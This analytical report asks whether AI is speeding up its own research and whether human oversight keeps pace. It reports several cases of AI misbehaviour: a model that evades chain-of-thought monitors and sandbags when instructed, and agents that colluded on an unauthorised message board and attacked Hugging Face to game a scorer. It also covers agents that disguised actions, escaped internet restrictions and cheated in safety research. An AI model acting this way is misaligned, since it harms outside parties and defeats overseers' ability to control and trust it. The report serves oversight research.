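Even a loop above the threshold might speed up progress in only some capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones need to improve for the loop to continue.

Suppose three successive doublings of efficiency take 12, 10 and 8 months, and add 4, 3 and 2 points to a measure of broad ability. AI research is accelerating, but growth in broad ability slows from 0.33 points a month to 0.30 and then 0.25. This could happen if better algorithms are enough to surpass people at well-defined optimisation, while other work requires data that companies don't have. For example, a model can't practise running a hospital millions of times a day, as it can with writing faster code.

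The group think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration could still affect mathematics, software and other fields where results are easy to check, and it might broaden later, for example if an AI working on benchmarks discovered how to learn from far fewer examples. The distinction makes their own calculation harder to interpret, because Epoch's index averages many abilities. If models improve faster at AI research than at everything else, a one-point gain on the index may add more research effort than it used to.

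An acceleration can also be brief. The growth spurts in the first section ended because AI improved one stage of training but not the other. Growth spurts can also end because a method reaches its limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. AI is likely to help first with tasks whose results take few resources to check, such as making finished models run faster, and later with tasks that take many resources to test properly, such as designing new kinds of network. Progress could therefore speed up noticeably and then slow down once the easy gains ran out.

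In a small-scale experiment by METR, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model whose training program people compete to make faster. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors' returns fell much more slowly, and they estimated that their labour cost about $2,500 for each further 1 per cent of speed. The agents' results came from a single run, so they illustrate how a plateau can happen but are a weaker guide to where the next model will plateau.

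### What the companies report

The best public evidence from inside a company is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which also shows how hard it is to infer a rate of progress from records of work. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer added eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024.

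Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their value. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent thought they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

If AI sped up only part of the job, that would produce a gap like the one between eightfold and fourfold. If coding and testing take 80 per cent of a project and become eight times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes 3.3 times as fast. The rest of the job can also grow. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic now that Claude writes so much of the code.

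Other figures concern research more directly. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The improvement between models is remarkable, and the task is one that AI research involves. But nobody had optimised the original program, so it had plenty of easy gains left, unlike the NanoGPT program that METR's agents worked on. The 52-fold figure also doesn't measure the rate of progress in AI, since Anthropic's own training programs presumably weren't 52 times slower than they could be.

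Anthropic also gave agents an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers working for about a week closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed all the experiments themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. Whitfill and Wu's second version describes this difficulty, in which a method works on small models but fails on large ones.

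The last of these tests concerns judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked several models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64 per cent of the time. Because the test includes only moments when the researcher chose badly, it doesn't show that Mythos has better judgement than researchers in general. The rise of 13 percentage points in five months is more informative than the 64 per cent score, although it depends on Claude judging the answers of Claude models fairly.

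Anthropic argues that most AI progress is incremental, so AI could greatly speed it up without having original ideas. Even if Claude never develops good research judgement, people would spend nearly all their time choosing research directions, and each person would direct far more work. This is a persuasive argument for a large speedup, but it doesn't show that the speedup would keep compounding, because choosing directions could limit the pace unless Anthropic finds more people who are good at it.

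None of these figures measures the feedback loop. Narayanan's objection to treating delegated research as faster progress also applies to the share of code that Claude writes. The twofold speed-up that METR reported at Anthropic comes closest to measuring pace. But a company with more staff and chips should progress faster even if its models contribute nothing, so the finding doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating without more staff and chips. The same applies to Anthropic's observation that the length of task AI can complete now doubles every four months, down from every seven.

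Outside observers face the same problem when judging whether a new release is a sign of acceleration. In spring 2026, Benjamin Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an acceleration led by Anthropic might have begun, but it was too early to tell. Mythos was a single data point, and an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it. Anthropic's revenue was growing fast partly because the company was catching up with OpenAI.

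### What researchers expect

Researchers at AI companies see more of this evidence than anyone else and tend to find the case for automated research stronger. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and non-profits in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

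Participants at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path from better coding to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Eleven of the 25 participants mentioned compute as a limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from coming up with good ideas, which they usually expected to be harder for AI. Two of those fifteen thought producing ideas would be easy and the bottleneck would be telling good ones from bad. Anthropic's test of next steps is meant to measure roughly that ability.

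Each group had an explanation for the other's view. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections prove false. Academics said decades of broken promises had created a culture of scepticism, and some said that colleagues who talked about an intelligence explosion risked looking like cranks. Sceptics answered that companies have investors to impress, and some company researchers acknowledged that people who already believe in an intelligence explosion often leave universities to join companies. These explanations are all plausible, so the split is not good evidence for either side.

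The sample limits what the study can show. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, but 157 did not take part, and those interested in the subject were probably more likely to agree. They found ten participants through personal contacts and recommendations. A single researcher worked out the themes, and Claude helped to sort the answers. The interviews took place before most of the evidence from 2026 was available. They are most useful as a record of what would change people's minds. One participant suggested watching for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive, which is not far from the nearly twelvefold gain that Cunningham and colleagues' figures require over 16 points.

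Forecasters were more doubtful at about the same time. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute, the combined gain from chips and algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, was 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts don't necessarily conflict, because an AI could build its successor even if the feedback loop were too weak to accelerate progress.

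### Measurements that would settle the question

Companies could narrow most of the uncertainty by publishing figures they already have. To estimate the return to research, outsiders need to know how much compute went into training the models released since 2024, and the breakdown of research spending that Chan and colleagues want companies to report. Cunningham and colleagues also ask what share of each company's technical advances AI produced, which would be more informative than the share of code AI wrote.

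Measuring how research effort responds to model capability requires an experiment. A company could give similar teams the same compute and randomly assign them models of different ability. If the return to research is 1, a model six points better on Epoch's index would have to make a team about 2.5 times as productive for the loop to sustain itself. At the 9 per cent rate, the team would be only 1.7 times as productive. The trial would have to count discoveries that work in full-size models, which takes longer than counting lines of code, and the company would have to repeat it as models improved.

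A similar trial could vary the amount of labour and compute to measure how well one replaces the other. It would be expensive with human researchers, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI systems in their place, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice the compute, or both. Doubling may be too small a change for the survey to help. If labour and compute start with equal weight, twice as many researchers raise output by 33 per cent at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and by 47 per cent at 2.58, and managers can't guess precisely enough to tell these apart. The gap would be wider with ten times as many researchers, which would raise output 1.8-fold in the first case and 4.6-fold in the second.

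Developers could also train models of several sizes with old and new methods to see which gains survive on a fixed budget. The most direct test would be to stop expanding a company's staff and stock of chips and see whether its algorithms kept improving at an increasing rate. Leading companies are unlikely to stop buying chips for this test, so outsiders will need the spending figures to estimate how much of any acceleration came from higher spending.

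## Is oversight keeping pace?

However strong the feedback loop is, it matters whether people can keep up with checking AI research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues propose ways to measure this, and define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight the research needs and the oversight people achieve. Companies and regulators disagree about how much oversight is enough, so they focus on changes in the gap. By this measure, oversight keeps pace if the gap doesn't widen.

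Several of their 14 proposed metrics concern oversight:

| What a company would measure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Share of staged sabotage attempts that its monitors catch | ability to catch real ones |
| Share of AI-produced work that turns out to have defects, sorted by how closely people checked it | the gap itself |
| Time researchers spend checking work | oversight achieved |
| Number and severity of real attempts by AI to undermine research | oversight needed |
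| Actions that AI may take without human approval | oversight needed |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions, and how closely people supervise it | oversight needed and achieved |

The defect rate tracks the gap most directly, but Chan and colleagues expect measuring it to take companies the most effort. Even if the rate stays constant, more defects slip through as output grows. At a rate of 2 per cent, a laboratory that goes from producing 1,000 pieces of work a month to 3,000 will let through 60 defects a month instead of 20. A constant rate may be good enough for ordinary bugs, but not for mistakes where even one would be a disaster.

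### Twice as much code to review

The most detailed evidence on human review comes from a mid-sized software company that is not an AI laboratory. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company attributed about 90 per cent of them to AI. The researchers compared developers before and after they started using AI with colleagues in the same months, and estimated that AI itself increased output roughly 1.5-fold.

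The company's total output of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

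People at this company did more reviewing in total, but it grew much more slowly than the work that needed it. On these figures, the number of changes that a person other than the author looked at rose about 2.4-fold, and the number that drew a written comment rose about 1.7-fold. The number that nobody except the author looked at rose about ninefold.

Review also became slower. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to acceptance, and 22 per cent longer from start to finish. They received 9 per cent more comments but went through no more rounds of revision, which suggests that they waited longer for attention rather than needing more repair. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' changes were accepted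 faster than people's on average. It suggests that the agents' changes may have been narrower in scope, which would reconcile the two results, because He and colleagues adjusted for size.

Code quality did not visibly decline. Reviewers accepted AI-written changes at about the same rate as others, although the overall acceptance rate dropped from 91 to 85 per cent. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

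He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out slower damage. Acceptance rates are a poor measure of quality once reviewers approve more changes without comment. Reversals happen only when someone notices a fault, and fewer people were now reading the code. The study is therefore good evidence that human review fell behind, but weak evidence about whether automated review made up for it.

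The same thing may be happening among AI developers, though less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the code repositories of 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. By the end of the period studied, 17 per cent of pull requests showed traces of AI use. Throughout the period, someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests without such traces. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That difference disappears when the analysis weights contributors equally, so a few very active contributors probably caused it.

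Changes by the contributors the study calls fleet operators received the least review. In the full sample, people reviewed less than 30 per cent of them. In repositories active throughout, they reviewed 40 per cent, down from about 50 per cent in early 2024, before developers had such tools. The ten-point fall is a fairer estimate than the full sample's twenty-point fall, which also reflects shifts in which repositories were active. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code, which suggests that they were paying less attention.

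### Reasoning that is harder to read

Companies can make up for reduced human review with AI monitors that read a model's chain of thought. This depends on the chain of thought containing evidence of misbehaviour, and the newest models include less of that evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

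OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade its monitors. They show what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. But the model's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports a decline in monitorability on the company's standard tests, some of which don't alter the signals the model gives the monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that monitorability was significantly lower for most output lengths, so the decline is not just a result of Astra writing less.

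OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. This could mean that Astra behaves better, that it hides more of its misbehaviour, or both. If both models misbehaved in 100 tasks, and a monitor caught 90 of Sol's cases but only 45 of Astra's, the flags would fall by half with no improvement in behaviour. OpenAI has other evidence, including tests of whether the model stays within its authorised scope, so the improvement may well be real. But as models become harder to monitor, a drop in flags becomes weaker evidence of safety.

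In 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. OpenAI's Astra model reportedly uses looped transformers, which run data through the same layers of the network several times and so can do more computation between written words. Outside researchers told Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) that this did not necessarily make Astra itself harder to monitor, but they feared that other companies would take the method further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Lermen had warned that automated researchers might choose less readable designs to save computing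 power, and human researchers have the same incentive.

### What overseers missed in July

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a July 2026 test of how well the company's models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation from one another and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them shared an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could pass tasks they could not solve. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, while others refused.

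METR did not examine how OpenAI had responded, so what is known about that comes from the company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its technical report give these dates:

| Date | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an early version of the message board, and others reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled later alerts did not grasp the significance of the board |
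| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the tests and the message board | On-call staff advised that the tests need not stop |
| 5 July | After a shared service failed, investigators found that it had been compromised | They repaired the service, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert pointed to unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff investigated and began stopping the tests |
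| 20 July | Investigators found evidence that linked the agents to the attack | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and began containing the agents |

The first message dates from 12 May, 69 days before OpenAI made the connection. The main attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. OpenAI learned of its part four days later, a week after the attack ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses how many chances the company had to act sooner.

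Staff received warnings but did not connect them. One team knew about the message board, another treated the June alert as part of a test, and a third repaired a broken service. As at Three Mile Island, each observation, taken alone, had a less alarming explanation.

Even afterwards, people could not read the whole record. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long transcripts. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and they used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. They found that agents had disguised some of their actions in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately read. If so, the agents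 tried and failed to corrupt the official record, but investigators still had to check whether they could trust what they were reading.

### Automated safety research

AI can also add to oversight by finding and correcting faults in other models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, power seeking, reward hacking and flattering agreement with a user's mistakes. For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the research literature, proposing training methods, trying them on a small model and sharing their results.

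For each test, a method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and perfect behaviour:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five such scores, which discouraged them from neglecting one test to do well on the others. Scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, for example, have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.40. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced a model's general ability.

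The leading method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held when another AI probed the model in open-ended conversations. Optimising against only one test did not produce improvements that generalised.

Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research proposed ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not help. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. The result is better evidence that agents can search cheaply through many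 methods than that they have better ideas. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for each human researcher.

Most of the models they repaired had only two to seven billion parameters. In a separate trial, agents using the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples to bring an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 close to the released version's scores. This is an encouraging case of a weaker system improving a stronger one, but it covers only the ten failures, not alignment as a whole.

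The agents sometimes cheated. The researchers excluded 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, or about 38, for offences such as imitating the test material or concealing a forbidden step. Claude Opus 4.8 also checked the agents' code before each run, so the agents and the checker may have shared blind spots. The true rate of cheating could be higher than 2.4 per cent, because that figure includes only the cases the researchers caught.

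The study's main limit, reflected in its title, is that the failures were already well characterised. Someone had noticed each one, defined it and built a test for it. The ten failures included reward hacking, which contributed to the July attack, but not unauthorised cooperation between agents. A company could ask automated researchers to train away such cooperation only after its staff understood what they were seeing, which took OpenAI more than two months.

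*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the danger in work that has no such tests. Automated research might produce a convincing case that the next model is safe while containing systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. The company would then confidently deploy an unsafe model. This could happen even if no AI were trying to sabotage the research. Chen and colleagues chose their problems partly to avoid this risk, so their success shows that oversight can improve quickly where faults are measurable, but not whether it can do so in harder cases.

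### Companies can pause

Leading companies did slow down in 2026, although Vinge had expected competition to make restraint impossible. By 23 July OpenAI had reported shutting down all work with the family of models behind the attack. It then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, because of the attack and the abilities of the forthcoming Astra. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI used the time to strengthen and test the security of its research systems, and moved staff to safety work.

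OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold for longer, while the company used smaller runs to check its safeguards and the models' behaviour. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says this run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI said the whole effort brought significant costs and delays.

Anthropic, whose models had also broken into real systems during tests, halted external cybersecurity evaluations. It paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

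OpenAI soon had to stop again after an agent in a training run got past a restriction on internet access on 20 September, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company stopped that run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. It set no end date and said training would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

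These pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop valuable work for weeks even in a competitive industry. They are weaker evidence that it would stop in time, since OpenAI's pauses followed failures. The companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to resume. Two weeks is short compared with the years that a lasting solution might take, and a company might be less willing to accept a longer pause if it expected its rivals to continue.

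### Skipped precautions or too much complexity?

OpenAI's account of the July incident supports the view that known precautions would have prevented much of the harm. The company already had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but they were not running on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In a later experiment, adding the instructions and software used in its public products made models more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task.

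OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. That explains why it did not block dangerous actions, but not why it failed to watch for them. A monitor that alerts staff does not make a model less capable, so OpenAI could have used one and still had an accurate test.

The choice of tasks was also a problem. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and some were probably impossible. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Removing broken tasks, or rewarding agents for reporting them, would have been a simple precaution, though OpenAI says checking every task is difficult at the scale of its training.

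Other parts of the incident fit the view that complexity was the deeper problem. The agents used flaws that nobody at OpenAI knew about and combined them in ways that tests of each part would have missed. Agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated through a service meant to deliver software, which is the kind of unintended interaction Perrow described. Training had also rewarded some of the behaviour behind the attack, which OpenAI discovered only when it reviewed the records.

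The estimate that monitoring would have worked also benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour after studying the attack. The agents in July wrote openly about what they were doing. Astra is less likely to do so, so monitoring that would have worked in July may work less well on later models.

A hundredfold reduction would have left seven attackers instead of 700. They would have had far fewer others to learn from, but the message board began with a single agent, and the number of agents is growing.

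On balance, the July attack is better evidence of neglected precautions than of a limit on what people can oversee. Several ordinary precautions were available, and staff had three warnings before the attack began. But complexity helps explain the neglect, because the staff who received each warning did not see how it was connected to the others. The September escape is harder to attribute to neglect, since it came after OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its systems, although OpenAI responded much faster than it had in July.

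### How to tell the two explanations apart

OpenAI has changed its rules, so future incidents will be better evidence of whether neglect or complexity was the main problem. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and tests that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In July, more than 50 agents found the main message board within a few hours, so half an hour would probably have been fast enough. If neglect was the main problem, escapes should become rarer and staff should stop them before they harm anyone outside the company. Complexity is the better explanation if serious escapes continue with every monitor running.

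Staff also need time to check alerts. Suppose a company monitors 100,000 runs a day and one in 1,000 sets off a false alarm. At 30 minutes each, the 100 false alarms take 50 hours of staff time a day. With ten times as many runs, the company needs either ten times as many hours or a monitor with a tenth of the false alarm rate. Oversight is keeping pace if monitors improve that quickly without missing more real cases.

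Staged sabotage would test this more directly. A company could instruct each new model to undermine a research project, first with the old monitor watching and then with the best new one. The old monitor will probably catch less as models improve. If better monitors restore the catch rate each time, oversight can keep pace with capability, as researchers working on debate and chains of overseers hope. If the rate keeps falling despite better monitors and more spending, oversight cannot keep pace, at least with those methods.

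Independent investigators could look for the causes of real incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants them to ask, among other questions, whether particular training runs taught the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would reliably remove its causes. If a company corrects the training and the behaviour disappears even in unfamiliar tests, it has found a fault that it can fix, but if the behaviour returns in another form, the cause probably remains. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and the company may have trained another model by then.

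For code review, a company could randomly send some AI-written changes to human reviewers and others only to automated ones, then have experts check both groups for serious defects. About 2,300 changes in each group would usually be enough to distinguish a defect rate of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent. The company that He and colleagues studied produced more than that in a month. If the two groups had similar defect rates, the fall in human review would matter much less than it appears. If the changes without human review were clearly worse, the company would know how much oversight it had given up for speed.
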